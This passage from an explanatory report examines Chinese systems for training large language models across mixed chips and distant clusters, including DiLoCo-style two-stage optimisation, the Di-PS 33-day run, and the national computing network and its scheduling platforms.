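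Separate copies would also make the work easier to balance. Moving layers between stages is a coarse adjustment, since taking one layer from a five-layer stage changes its load by 20 percent. In *ETH*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead give faster groups of chips more text per step. If one group has Huawei's Ascend 910B2 (376 trillion operations per second) and an equally large group has the 910B4 (280 trillion), a batch of 1,024 sequences can be divided into 587 and 437. Moving one sequence changes a group's load by only about 0.2 percent, and it doesn't affect memory use because each group still processes its share in micro-batches of the same size.

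ETH trained up to twice as fast as HexiScale and up to 1.84 times as fast as Metis, two earlier systems that balance layers. It works best with large batches, and was at most 10 percent faster with only four sequences per step. Yu and colleagues also ran a longer accuracy test than H2's, training a 70-billion-parameter model for 2,000 steps. ETH's loss differed from that of the earlier systems by only about 0.1 percent. But they mixed only chips that came from the same maker and shared the same software, either different versions of the Ascend 910B or two kinds of Nvidia GPU. They tested scaling on up to 128 chips, although the set-up for their largest model lists 1,024. ETH's way of dividing text and HetCCL's way of adding gradients would complement each other in a cluster with chips from several makers, but the two teams tested them separately.

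HeteroAuto accepts any division that fits in memory, even if it leaves almost none free. Meng and colleagues argue that this is risky because memory use fluctuates during a long run, and a brief peak on one chip can stop the whole run. MemX therefore looks for divisions that are fast and leave a similar share of memory free on every chip. On a cluster of six Nvidia GPUs, the division it chose was 9.3 percent slower than the fastest one but had the best overall balance of speed and memory.

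MemX measures a small number of divisions and trains a statistical model to predict the rest, instead of testing thousands. Its predictions of the time per step were off by an average of 12 percent on a cluster of 20 GPUs from three makers. It can compare 31,240 divisions in under 27 seconds. The results for clusters of 40 and 60 GPUs come from simulations, so there is no evidence yet that the predictions would hold for a thousand chips. H2, the oldest of these systems, still has the largest published test.

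### DeepLink and the 1,500 km announcement

The H2 paper does not mention any distance between the chips. Two months later, on 21 July 2025, the laboratory announced DeepLink, a system for training models on mixed chips across distant computing centers. According to PANews' *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory releases ultra-large-scale cross-domain mixed training* (2025), which cites the state-run service Xinhua Finance, DeepLink supports long, stable training of models with hundreds of billions of parameters across centers more than 1,000 km apart. The main example is a connection of over 1,500 km between Shanghai and Jinan. The announcement also mentions mixed training between centers in Beijing, Shanghai and Guizhou, and says DeepLink has been used on the computing platforms of China Telecom, China Unicom and SenseTime.

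Shanghai and Jinan are only about 720 km apart in a straight line, so the reported 1,500 km is probably the length of the fiber, which may follow a roundabout route or pass through other cities. As in China Telecom's tests, the discrepancy makes little difference to the delay.

The claim is technically plausible, because H2's design suits long links. If each site has its own makes of chip, the boundary between sites can also be a boundary between pipeline stages, and only the results of one layer cross it. The 100-billion-parameter model passes on 8,192 two-byte numbers per token. At 114,000 tokens per second, that is 1.9 gigabytes, or about 15 gigabits, per second in each direction, less than 1 percent of the capacity of China Telecom's 500 km link. Light takes 7.5 milliseconds to travel through 1,500 km of fiber, while with eight copies of the model each stage would spend almost 300 milliseconds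 on a micro-batch, so the chips could easily work on other micro-batches during the delay.

But the DeepLink announcement does not give the kinds or number of chips, the name of the model, the number of training tokens, the length of the run or the relative efficiency. "Supports" may refer to a completed model, a test of a few hours or only a software feature. 周 and colleagues cite the 1,500 km result, which they describe as joint work with China Telecom and China Unicom, as a sign of progress, then immediately complain about how few details the industry discloses. They add that engineers set up and tuned almost all such runs by hand, with hardly any end-to-end automatic scheduling. Their own laboratory develops such scheduling software, but nothing in the announcement contradicts them.

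The laboratory has since extended DeepLink to scientific computing. In March 2026 it launched a platform that connects supercomputing centers with AI computing centers across the country and schedules work among them, according to the state news agency Xinhua. Xinhua's report gives no results from training a model. *Di-PS*, by Li, Chen and colleagues, some of whom also worked on H2, describes a different way to train across distant clusters and includes measurements from a long run.

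## A 33-day run over nine clusters

Di-PS is the best-documented Chinese system for training one model on several clusters. Li and colleagues used it to train a 100-billion-parameter model for 33 days on up to 10,112 accelerators in nine clusters. They work at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to China's military. They presented the system in May 2026 at NSDI, an American conference on networked systems.

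They used several clusters mostly for practical reasons. By their estimate, a network that connects 10,000 chips at full bandwidth needs about 400 large switches, while ten separate networks of 1,000 chips need 240. Smaller clusters are also easier to power and cool, and they suit everyday work because more than 98 percent of language-model jobs need fewer than 100 chips. Large uniform clusters are also scarce. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues put the share of clusters with fewer than 10,000 chips at about 85 percent, citing the research group Epoch AI. That figure counts clusters rather than chips, so the other 15 percent could contain most of the chips.

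### Two-stage optimization

China Telecom needed 3.2 terabits per second between its sites because its chips combined gradients at every step. The clusters in the Di-PS run exchanged data only about every two hours, over ordinary connections of 10 to 25 gigabits per second. The method that makes this possible comes from Google DeepMind, where Douillard, Feng and colleagues described it in *DiLoCo* (2023). One round has four steps:

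1. Every cluster starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each cluster trains its copy alone for H steps on its own share of the data. In the simplest version, every step changes each parameter by the rule: new value = old value − inner rate × gradient.
3. Each cluster subtracts its finished copy from the one it started with. The difference is the "pseudo-gradient", because the next step treats it like a gradient.
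4. An outer optimizer averages the pseudo-gradients, updates the shared model and sends it back to the clusters.

If H is 1 and both stages use the simple rule, this is ordinary data parallelism. If H is 500, the clusters communicate 500 times less often. Inside the clusters, Douillard and colleagues use AdamW instead of the simple rule. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients. Each cluster keeps its own averages from one round to the next, as Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) note in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, so only the parameters have to cross the link.

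The outer optimizer uses Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next:

momentum = μ × previous momentum + average pseudo-gradient

new shared model = old shared model − outer rate × (average pseudo-gradient + μ × momentum)

In their controlled tests, Li and colleagues set the outer rate to 0.7 and μ to 0.8. If the clusters keep moving a parameter by the same amount in the same direction, the momentum builds up to five times that amount. The shared model then moves 0.7 × (1 + 0.8 × 5), or 3.5 times as far per round as the clusters moved it. The outer step therefore does more than average the clusters' changes. *Smoothing DiLoCo with Primal Averaging for Faster Training of LLMs* (2025) describes a version for a single cluster, where there is nothing to average. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging without momentum performed poorly.

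They tested the method on small models. With DiLoCo, a model with 150 million parameters, trained on eight groups of chips with 500 steps per round, reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data parallelism with the same amount of data and computing. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Merging less often did little harm at first, with 1,000 steps per round giving a perplexity only 2.9 percent higher than 50 steps. The largest model had 400 million parameters, 1/250 as many as the one in the Di-PS run.

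Two-stage optimization also makes it easier to mix chips. Douillard and colleagues pointed out that chips within a cluster should be alike, but different clusters can use different types. H2's designers had to get chips from different makers to pass results to each other for every micro-batch. In two-stage training, each cluster uses its chip maker's software throughout, and the clusters exchange only finished parameters.

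The drawback is that every cluster must be able to train the whole model by itself. The parameters, gradients and optimizer data of a 100-billion-parameter model typically take up about 1.6 terabytes, which would fill 50 chips with 32 gigabytes each, before counting intermediate results. A trillion-parameter model would need 500 such chips. A large run of this kind therefore cannot use small groups of leftover chips, though a pipeline could still include them.

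### Why unequal clusters cause trouble

In DiLoCo's original form, all clusters merge their results at the same moment, so the fast ones wait for the slowest. The nine clusters in the production run had peak speeds from 229 to 479 quadrillion operations per second, 3,264 in total. If each did the same amount of work per round and reached the same share of its peak, the nine would together deliver 9 × 229, or about 2,060, which is 63 percent of their capacity. Removing the slowest cluster would make the run faster, because the other eight could each advance at 330, the next-lowest peak, and together deliver about 2,640.

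In a separate study, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) also found large delays in existing synchronous methods. Fast GPUs spent up to 20.9 percent of their running time waiting for slower ones, and GPUs on average spent 65.8 percent of their running time on synchronization.

Slow links cause a similar problem. Clusters usually add up their updates jointly, so the slowest connection limits all of them. Li and colleagues showed this by exchanging a 100-billion-parameter model among four clusters. Three had connections of 10 gigabits per second, and as the researchers slowed the fourth from 10 to 1, the group's average communication time rose.

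The obvious remedy, letting each cluster merge whenever it finishes, makes some updates stale. Suppose one cluster needs an hour per round and another needs two. By the time the slow cluster delivers its update, the fast one has merged twice, so the slow cluster's changes are based on an old version of the model. If both clusters found the same error, the shared model receives the correction twice and overshoots, and momentum carries the overshoot into later rounds. Liu, Chhaparia and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous Local-SGD Training for Language Modeling*, identified the combination of momentum and stale updates as a key difficulty. In their tests, simple asynchronous training needed more iterations than synchronous training, even though it updated the model more often. They solved the problem for models of up to 150 million parameters by delaying the momentum and giving slower machines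 fewer steps per round.

Li and colleagues got a worse result with simple asynchronous DiLoCo, which failed to converge when they trained a billion-parameter model on four simulated clusters whose speeds differed by 10 to 40 percent.

### A central server for the model

Di-PS keeps the shared model on a central group of computers, the parameter servers. Each cluster exchanges data with them directly, so a slow link delays mainly the cluster that uses it. For a 100-billion-parameter model, the shared parameters, the outer optimizer's data and the incoming updates take at least 2,000 gigabytes of memory. Li and colleagues spread them over 16 "follower" servers, each of which stores some of the model's layers. These are ordinary CPU servers without accelerators, which training clusters often have to spare. A "leader" coordinates them:

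1. A cluster that has finished its steps asks the leader for permission to send its parameters.
2. The leader works out which chips should send which layers to which followers, and in what order.
3. The cluster sends its parameters to the followers.
4. The leader checks the updates for abnormalities, and the followers apply the outer optimizer to their layers.
5. The clusters that took part in this round fetch the new model and continue training.

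For the second step, the leader uses a simple scheduling rule. Each pipeline stage in a cluster has one sender. The leader goes through the senders in order and assigns each the first layer it has not yet sent. If another sender is already using the follower that stores that layer, the layer waits for the next turn. A cluster with eight stages can therefore use at most eight followers at once, while one with 16 stages can use all the followers. In the production run, this limit slowed the clusters with the fewest stages, which took about 195 seconds to send the model, compared with 60 for one with more stages. The rule does not guarantee the best schedule, but it lets the leader plan for a newly arrived cluster without changing the plans of the others.

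Before each update, the leader waits a short time in case another cluster is about to finish, since a cluster that just misses the update has to wait until it is over. Li and colleagues choose the waiting time that minimizes

expected cost = waiting time + C × e^(−λ × waiting time)

where C is the delay for a cluster that misses the round and λ is the rate at which clusters arrive. The best waiting time is ln(C × λ) ÷ λ. In the production run, an update and the download after it took up to 245 seconds. If clusters were arriving once a minute, the leader should wait 60 × ln(245 ÷ 60), or 84 seconds. If nine clusters on a two-hour cycle were evenly spread, one would arrive every 800 seconds, the logarithm would be negative, and the leader should not wait at all.

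### Filtering abnormal updates

The parameter servers take part in every merge, so they can compare each new update with earlier ones. Di-PS uses the length of the update (its norm, roughly the total size of all the changes) to calculate a score:

score = (length − average length) ÷ standard deviation

The average and standard deviation are running values that give the newest update a weight of 2 percent. The leader excludes an update if its score is more than three times the highest recent score. For example, if updates have had an average length of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the highest recent score was 1.5, the leader excludes any update longer than 14.5.

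The followers then average the remaining updates, weighting each by the number of tokens its cluster has trained on. If the average is longer than 1, they shrink it to 1, which limits the damage from any one round.

The filter detects only unusually large updates, so a stale one of normal size would pass. In practice the combination was enough to stabilize the billion-parameter model on four simulated clusters, even when their speeds differed by up to 200 percent. Li and colleagues also prove that the error of asynchronous two-stage training shrinks in proportion to

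delay ÷ T + noise ÷ √T

where T is the number of outer updates. The first term falls faster, so delay matters less and less as training goes on. The proof, however, uses the simple rule in both stages. It does not include AdamW, momentum or the filter, so the evidence that the real system converges is experimental.

Very slow clusters remain a problem. In early small-scale experiments, Li and colleagues found that when cluster speeds differed more than a hundredfold, the system discarded many of the slow clusters' updates, wasting the computation that produced them. This did not happen in the production run.

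### The controlled tests

Li and colleagues compared Di-PS with other methods on three sets of 16 clusters, most of them no bigger than a single server. The first set had real differences in hardware, ranging from servers with one or two Nvidia H800s or A100s to ones with eight or 16 old gaming cards, and its fastest cluster was 8.18 times as fast as its slowest. The second had one H800 per cluster and the third had eight, with artificial delays of up to 100 percent to make the speeds differ. One cluster in each set had a connection of 10, 5 or 1 gigabits per second, and the others had 10.

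Di-PS trained 1.27 to 4.67 times as fast as synchronous DiLoCo and up to 1.6 times as fast as simple asynchronous DiLoCo, which does not converge. The gain over synchronous DiLoCo depends on how unequal the clusters are. With artificial delays spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the average cluster is about 1.4 times as fast as the slowest, so avoiding waits can make training at most about 1.4 times as fast. The largest gains probably come from the real servers, which differed far more, or from the slowest links. The production clusters were much more alike. By the calculation above, not having to wait would have made the production run about 1.6 times as fast (3,264 ÷ 2,060).

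In a separate test, the researchers added the 16 real servers one at a time, first eight identical ones and then the rest from fastest to slowest. Synchronous DiLoCo was fastest with 12 servers, and each slower server added after that reduced its total speed. Di-PS kept getting faster and reached over 98 percent of the speed the servers would have had without any communication.

The tests of model quality are less conclusive. The billion-parameter models scored 26 to 27 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, whatever the method. Guessing gives 25 percent, so the test cannot distinguish good training from bad at this size. A 14-billion-parameter model, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, is more informative:

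| Training method | Reasoning (BBH) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Reading (DROP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 69.44 | 77.08 | 70.34 |
| Synchronous DiLoCo | 68.41 | 73.37 | 64.58 |
| Di-PS | 72.61 | 76.10 | 68.17 |

Di-PS did better than synchronous DiLoCo on all three tests and slightly worse than data parallelism on two. These scores are very high for a model trained from scratch on 128 GPUs, so the researchers probably started from Alibaba's published weights. If so, the results show that merging does not damage an already capable model, which is easier to achieve than training one from scratch.

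Other researchers disagree about how much asynchronous training reduces model quality. Shin and colleagues say that stale updates in recent asynchronous methods make models less accurate. *HALoS*, a 2025 design with a parameter server in each region and a global one above them, reportedly matched the quality of fully synchronous training and converged up to 7.5 times as fast as synchronous methods.

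### The nine clusters

For the production run, Li and colleagues give the number of chips, the total peak speed, the number of failures and the average time between failures for each type of cluster. The speed per chip and the time in the run follow from these figures:

| Type | Clusters | Chips in each | Peak speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | Failures | Time in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
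| A | 5 | 1,024 | 370 | 3 | 33 days |
| B | 1 | 896 | 370 | 1 | 33 days |
| C | 1 | 1,472 | 224 | 4 | about 29 days |
| D | 1 | 448 | 512 | 2 | about 6 days |
| E | 1 | 2,176 | 220 | 31 | about 28 days |

The total of 10,112 chips includes cluster D, so the run was at full size for at most about six days. Even if every cluster used all its chips whenever it took part, the run averaged about 9,200 chips.

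Li and colleagues do not name the chips. They call them all NPUs, which is also their word for Nvidia's GPUs. None of the four speeds matches Nvidia's A100 and A800 (312 trillion) or its H100, H800 and H200 (about 990 trillion), so the chips were probably Chinese. The 370 trillion of clusters A and B is close to the estimates for Huawei's Ascend 910B, and the 512 trillion of cluster D equals the speed of a chip that Tang and colleagues describe in their work on H2. DeepLink's *多训练芯片通用框架(ditorch)*, a page of its software documentation, lists 100-billion-parameter training as working on eight of nine types of accelerator, which come from Nvidia and seven Chinese makers, including Huawei, MetaX, Biren and Hygon. Any of them might have been in the run. The run used chips of at least three clearly different speeds, so it certainly counts as mixed-chip training, and it was about four times as large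 as H2's largest test.

The distances between the clusters are also undisclosed. Li and colleagues describe the clusters as geographically distributed but do not say how many datacenters or cities were involved. Nobody has linked the run to the distant centers in the laboratory's DeepLink announcement, which PANews reported, so some or all of the nine clusters may have shared a site.

But distance matters much less here than in China Telecom's tests. A delay of a few milliseconds is negligible when the clusters spend several minutes exchanging data every two hours. A distant cluster needs a connection of about 10 gigabits per second, which is far easier to obtain than one of several terabits.

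### Failures

The clusters had 41 failures in 33 days, and 31 of them were in cluster E, which was new. The most common failure was a breakdown in communication among chips within a cluster (17 cases, with an average recovery time of 42 minutes). Faults in the clusters' management software took longest to fix, almost 160 minutes on average.

Each cluster regularly sends the leader a short signal, called a heartbeat, to show that it is working. After three missed heartbeats, the leader removes the cluster from the merging process, and the others carry on. A cluster that joins or returns first downloads the latest model. Li and colleagues had cut the training data into many more pieces than there were clusters, so that each cluster would train on a representative mixture however many took part.

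This isolation saved about as much time as communication took. Recovery from the 41 failures took 49 hours in total, or 6 percent of the run. Each failure stopped only one cluster under Di-PS, but would have stopped all nine in a synchronous run.

The parameter servers failed four times. Three failures affected followers, which recovered in three minutes on average. The leader failed once and was down for 44 minutes, mostly because the software that restarts it was slow to detect the failure. The clusters kept training during this time but could not merge.

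### The 6 percent overhead

Li and colleagues put the time lost to splitting the run at about 6 percent. In each exchange, type A clusters spent 195 seconds sending, 110 on the update and 135 fetching the new model, for a total of 440 seconds in roughly two hours, or 6 percent. Cluster C spent 237 seconds, or 3 percent.

The figure is thus a share of time, and the researchers did not compare the run with one at a single site. The figure also leaves out any loss in how much the model learned from each token, which depends on how often the clusters merge. In the tests with a billion-parameter model, 64 or 128 steps per round worked best, and longer rounds slowed learning. The number of steps per round in the production run is not public. Merging twice as often would have raised the overhead to almost 12 percent, so the low figure may partly reflect a choice to merge rarely.

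Larger models would need better connections. On the same servers and links, exchanging a trillion parameters would take ten times as long, over an hour. Li and colleagues say their followers were idle more than 95 percent of the time. That spare capacity leaves room for more clusters, but it would not shorten each exchange. They say Di-PS could be combined with newer versions of DiLoCo, which send the model in parts while training continues.

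### How much computing the run did

The model used all its parameters for every token and trained on 2.3 trillion tokens:

6 × 100 × 10⁹ × 2.3 × 10¹² = 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Thirty-three days is 2.85 million seconds, so the run averaged 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. An H100, which has the same peak speed as an H200, delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ per second at 40 percent utilization. The run's average throughput therefore equaled that of roughly 1,200 H100s.

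This estimate assumes exactly 100 billion parameters, but the model's published dimensions suggest about 103 billion, which would raise it by 3 percent. It is an average over only the 33 days, during which clusters joined and left the run.

Even so, the run was slow for the number of chips it used. The clusters' combined peak speed, weighted by the time each spent in the run, was about 3.0 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and the run achieved 16 percent of it. China Telecom reached 34 percent with TeleChat2 on Ascend chips in a single cluster. The overhead and the failures explain only a small part of the difference. Some clusters may have been incomplete for part of the run, and some chips may have performed far below their rated speed. It took about eight of these chips to do the work of one H100. The run used a fifth of the training compute of TeleChat2-115B, which is little compared with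 the largest current runs.

### The finished model

The model compares well with models from 2024. It beat Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on all seven tests that Li and colleagues report, and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B on five. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B beat it on five. On MMLU, it scored 81.4, compared with 79.3 for Llama 3.1 70B, 84.4 for Llama 3.1 405B and 85.0 for Qwen2.5-72B.

But part of the model's ability probably comes from training before the 33-day run, the length and location of which are unknown. The researchers' description of the algorithm begins with an "initial pretrained model", and their chart of the production run shows losses only between about 1.4 and 2.0. An untrained model guessing at random among the 92,544 tokens in H2's vocabulary would start at 11.4. The model's scores are also evidence of earlier training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, using over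 four times as much computing, and it would be surprising if the Di-PS run had beaten it starting from an untrained model.

The researchers also did not train the same model at one site for comparison, which would have been very expensive. The production run shows that nine unequal clusters can train a large model together for a month without the training becoming unstable. It is unknown how much the model would have gained from ordinary synchronous training on the same data, and the best evidence on this is still the test with 14 billion parameters.

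## The national computing network

Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners connected nine clusters for one training run. The Chinese government's national integrated computing network (全国一体化算力网) is meant to connect computing centers across the country permanently and allocate their capacity jointly. If this network could turn any group of centers into one training cluster, China's total stock of chips would matter more than the size of its largest site. So far, it mostly helps customers find a site with free chips.

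### From "East Data, West Computing" to a national network

Eastern China has most of the demand for computing but is short of land and electricity, while the west has plenty of both. In February 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing" (东数西算) to send suitable work west. It approved eight hubs and planned ten large groups of datacenters. CTYun, China Telecom's cloud business, lists the hubs as Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta, the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area, Chengdu-Chongqing, Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia (天翼云, 2022).

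In December 2023 five authorities issued "implementing opinions" on turning this into a national network. They wanted the hubs to receive more than 60 percent of the country's new computing capacity by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023). They also called for better use of existing capacity and for ways to combine capacity with different owners, locations and hardware. In *深入实施“东数西算”工程* (2024), an official of the National Data Administration said that training and running AI models could move west because they tolerate delay, but that self-driving cars and securities trading need computing nearby. Moving training west here means running the whole job at a western site, not splitting it between east and west.

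A government action plan of October 2023 also set delay targets of 1 millisecond within cities and 5 milliseconds within hubs. By August 2025, 环球网 (2025) reported delays of at most 20 milliseconds between hubs, at most 5 between a group of datacenters and the main cities nearby, and 1 within a region. Light takes 20 milliseconds to travel 4,000 km through fiber, so better equipment can reduce the delay on the longest routes only slightly.

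China's AI computing capacity has grown much faster than anyone could connect it. It rose from 788 exaflops (1 exaflops is 10¹⁸ operations per second) in June 2025 to 2,185 a year later, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). If the figures count 16-bit operations, as is usual, the 2026 total equals the peak speed of about 2.2 million H200s. At 40 percent of that speed, China's AI chips together could repeat the pretraining of TeleChat2-115B in a little over two hours. But the total includes chips that companies already use for other work, and no existing system could run one model on all of them.

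In May 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued an action plan for connecting computing centers, *算力互联互通行动计划* (2025). It set deadlines of 2026 for common standards, identifiers and rules, and 2028 for connecting most of the country's public computing capacity in a standard way. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) reports that the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, also calls for further work on East Data, West Computing. In September 2026 MIIT published its own five-year plan for the sector, with a target of 9,800 exaflops by 2030 and a total of 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion) for information infrastructure.

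All of these are official policy, but a widely reported plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on AI datacenters is not known to be. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) described it in June as a five-year plan, still being drafted, that would use 80 percent Chinese technology. PCWPlus' *Kína brutális pénzt öntene az AI-adatközpontokba, de a chipek keresztbe tehetnek*, which cites Bloomberg, adds that the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, was preparing it. China Mobile and China Telecom could run most of the centers, and a connected national network would follow by 2028. MIIT's 3.8 trillion yuan covers information infrastructure in general, so it does not confirm this plan.

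### How Xirang finds chips for a customer

China Telecom's platform Xirang illustrates how the network operates. In March 2025 it offered 22 exaflops of the company's own AI computing and 27 from partners, according to 天翼云 (2025). Software plug-ins and gateways connect the partners' centers to the platform, which can then schedule and sell their capacity alongside China Telecom's.

A white paper on scheduling by 罗, 张 and colleagues (2025), *东数西算算网协同调度业务场景白皮书*, from Purple Mountain Laboratories and a government information center, describes the usual steps in more detail. Suppose a company wants to adapt an existing model to its own data and needs 64 Ascend chips for three days:

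1. The owners of computing centers register their chips, memory, storage and prices with the platform. Under MIIT's rules, each stock of capacity also receives an identifier that encodes its owner, location, type and specifications.
2. The centers regularly report how much of this capacity is free.
3. The company states what it needs. 天翼云 lists region, type of chip and cost as typical requirements, and Xirang searches for a suitable provider across the country.
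4. The platform sends the data to the chosen center and starts the task there.
5. The platform meters the use, bills the company and pays the center's owner. Here the company has used 64 × 72, or 4,608 card-hours, one of the units that MIIT suggests.

A card-hour is a poor unit of comparison, because an hour on one chip may be worth three on another, depending on the task. MIIT's action plan therefore asks for common rules on measuring, pricing and trading computing. 周 and colleagues say that many businesses also hesitate to rent from public clouds because their data isn't allowed to leave the premises, is slow to move, or might not be safe in the cloud.

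The official plan for regional and industry platforms, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, distinguishes companies that supply chips, those that resell capacity and schedule tasks, and those that provide the lines between centers. A carrier such as China Telecom can do all three. Local companies build the marketplaces, and telecom regulators assign the identifiers and monitor the market.

Xirang is one of many such platforms. The National Supercomputing Internet gives customers access to supercomputing centers, and seven city computing centers joined it in August 2025. A separate national computing service platform has more than 10,000 business users and over 200 providers, and is gradually connecting to platforms in 31 provincial-level regions, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). MIIT's action plan calls for common standards across the national, local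 and company platforms, which would otherwise be fragmented, as the chips they offer already are.

周 and colleagues say that most of these platforms are really online marketplaces, which publish prices and introduce buyers to sellers but cannot schedule tasks. Some companies do schedule tasks, but only on machines they rent wholesale and resell in smaller portions. 周 and colleagues argue that a true network would automatically choose the best site for each task, regardless of who owned the site.

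### Scheduling a task and splitting a run

罗 and colleagues describe both job scheduling and split training. The two begin in much the same way, but make very different demands on the network:

| Step | Scheduling a whole task | Splitting one training run |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Data, chips, storage and price | The same, plus the delay and bandwidth needed between sites |
| Choice of site | One site with enough free chips | Several sites, each with its own part of the work |
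| Preparation | Copy the data to the site, then release the connection | Copy the data and software to every site, then open connections between the sites |
| Training | Chips exchange data only within the site | Sites exchange data throughout the run |
| End | Return the result and free the chips | Save the model, free the chips at every site and release the connections |

A scheduled task therefore uses the long-distance network only briefly. Ten trillion tokens of training text take up roughly 40 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit link can carry in under an hour. With data parallelism between two sites, the 177-billion-parameter model from China Telecom's 500 km run would send 40 terabytes in each direction every 113 steps. At the speed calculated earlier, 113 steps take a little over an hour, and the transfers would continue for weeks in a full run.

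If ten centers each have 60 idle chips, a scheduler can place a 60-chip task in each, but a task that needs 500 chips has to wait. 罗 and colleagues say that small internet companies and research groups often face this problem when pretraining a model. Their design would let several centers share a pretraining run for a model of up to around 100 billion parameters, and they aim to keep communication overhead within 10 percent.

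The network mostly provides scheduling. CTYun presents Xirang's matching service as a way to find a supplier, and its other examples are similar. One university used Xirang to connect its departments' scattered machines, and Shenzhen, Beijing, Shanghai and Suzhou have used it to build city computing networks. For the largest models, 天翼云 (2024) describes Xirang supporting training on a single cluster rather than providing access to other sites. Xirang provided faster computing and quick recovery from faults when China Telecom trained its trillion-parameter model on a domestic cluster of 10,000 chips.

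### Why the chips are scattered, and how many are idle

Local governments had good reasons to build their own datacenters, which bring investment and whose output and taxes normally count towards the place where they stand. 杨 and 何 (2022) report in the newspaper 中国证券报 that Qingyang, a city in Gansu that the programme had chosen as a site, started seven projects worth almost 2 billion yuan in the first half of 2022 and was building a computing park of more than 1,100 hectares. An official of the State Information Center told them that eastern and western cities should share the resulting GDP and tax revenue. Without such an arrangement, a city has little reason to pay for chips in another province, even if they would be more useful there.

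The central government's 2021 plan for the hubs already warned against a rush to build and a mismatch between supply and demand. The later rule that 60 percent of new capacity should go to the hubs limits the scattering, but the hubs are spread over eight regions, and the other 40 percent can go anywhere. The carriers also have reasons to spread out. CTYun planned two clusters of 10,000 chips for large-scale work, along with smaller sites in more than 280 cities to run models and cloud computers close to their users.

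The same State Information Center official said that one reason for East Data, West Computing was to reduce datacenter vacancy in central and western China. 周 and colleagues describe a second wave of idle capacity in 2025. Many companies had rented large clusters to train their own general models but gave up after DeepSeek released strong models for free, and occupancy at many centers fell sharply.

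None of these accounts gives a nationwide count of idle AI chips, and the situation may have changed, since Chinese developers now complain of a shortage of computing power. A shortage can exist alongside idle chips because a developer that needs thousands of good chips in one place gains nothing from a few dozen old ones in each of a hundred cities. He Baohong, chief engineer of a government research academy, told China Daily in September 2026 that attention had shifted from building computing centers to whether businesses could find and use them.

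### Joining centers with different owners

Connecting a center to a marketplace is fairly easy. The center's management software must identify users, report free capacity, start tasks and meter usage through a common interface. 周 and colleagues show that splitting one training run between centers with different owners requires much more.

Two centers that planned their internal networks independently may have given the same address to different machines. A proposed virtual network would run on top of the existing ones and keep the addresses apart without rebuilding either center. It must also keep each customer's traffic separate.

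When each center keeps its own waiting list, training runs that need servers at two centers can block each other. Suppose two centers each have six free servers, and two runs each need five servers at both. If one center reserves servers for the first run and the other reserves them for the second, each run holds half of its servers and waits for the other half. Neither can begin, and ten servers sit idle. The proposed solution is a shared waiting list. Software at each center reorders the local list to match the shared one, so that both centers start the same run first.

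The owners must also agree on whose work takes priority. One center may rank its customers from VIP 0 to VIP 3 while another distinguishes administrators from normal users, so the platform needs a table that translates between the two. An urgent run may displace less important tasks only if every center involved can make room at once. If one center later takes its chips back, the others must stop their parts of the run and free their chips too.

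These measures work only if the centers' owners let an outside platform reorder their waiting lists and interrupt their own customers' jobs, and agree on how to divide the income from a shared run. Better software cannot secure that agreement, and a center with enough local customers has little reason to give it. In June 2026 a manager at the computer maker Lenovo still described the country's computing centers as numerous but uncooperative, and hoped that common standards would change this, according to 中国证券报 (2026).

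### A base for large training runs, or for small jobs?

The government wants the network to support large training runs. MIIT's action plan includes mixed-chip training on clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 chips, for models with up to ten trillion parameters, but sets no separate deadline. The largest mixed-chip run described so far used Di-PS on about 10,000 chips. A government list of research tasks also includes building, by 2026, a platform that can train trillion-parameter models on 10,000 chips for at least 30 days without interruption. The platform must support several kinds of hardware, but the chips need not be at different sites. Managing mixed chips across regions is a separate task on the list.

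The connections may already be good enough for some kinds of split training. 罗 and colleagues base their work on a project that links all eight hubs and several supercomputing centers at 400 gigabits per second, an eighth of the bandwidth in China Telecom's 500 km run. With data parallelism, exchanging gradients for the model in that run would take 7 seconds instead of 0.9, and relative efficiency would fall from 97 to about 83 percent. Pipeline parallelism would use only about 6 percent of the link, and a Di-PS cluster can work with 10 to 25 gigabits per second. These estimates assume that other customers leave enough of the link free.

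Bandwidth is also becoming cheaper. Renting a 100-gigabit line between Jinan and Beijing cost more than a million yuan a year in 2024 but 200,000 to 300,000 in 2026, according to 中国证券报. At the 2026 prices, the 3.2 terabits per second of the 500 km run would cost 6 to 10 million yuan a year (roughly $1 million to $1.4 million), which is little compared with the price of a thousand advanced accelerators.

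Demand is the greater obstacle. 周 and colleagues expect customers who train large general models to prefer one site, and would rather they move servers into the same building than split a training run between distant ones. These customers rent a whole cluster for years, and 周 and colleagues joke that a supplier can live on one such order for three years. The contracts are worth tens of millions of yuan or more, so the parties negotiate them in person. The customers often understand the hardware better than the supplier does, and a standardized platform would only slow them down. By contrast, a business that adapts a model on a few dozen chips for three days knows little about hardware and does not care where the chips are, as long as the result is good, quick and cheap.

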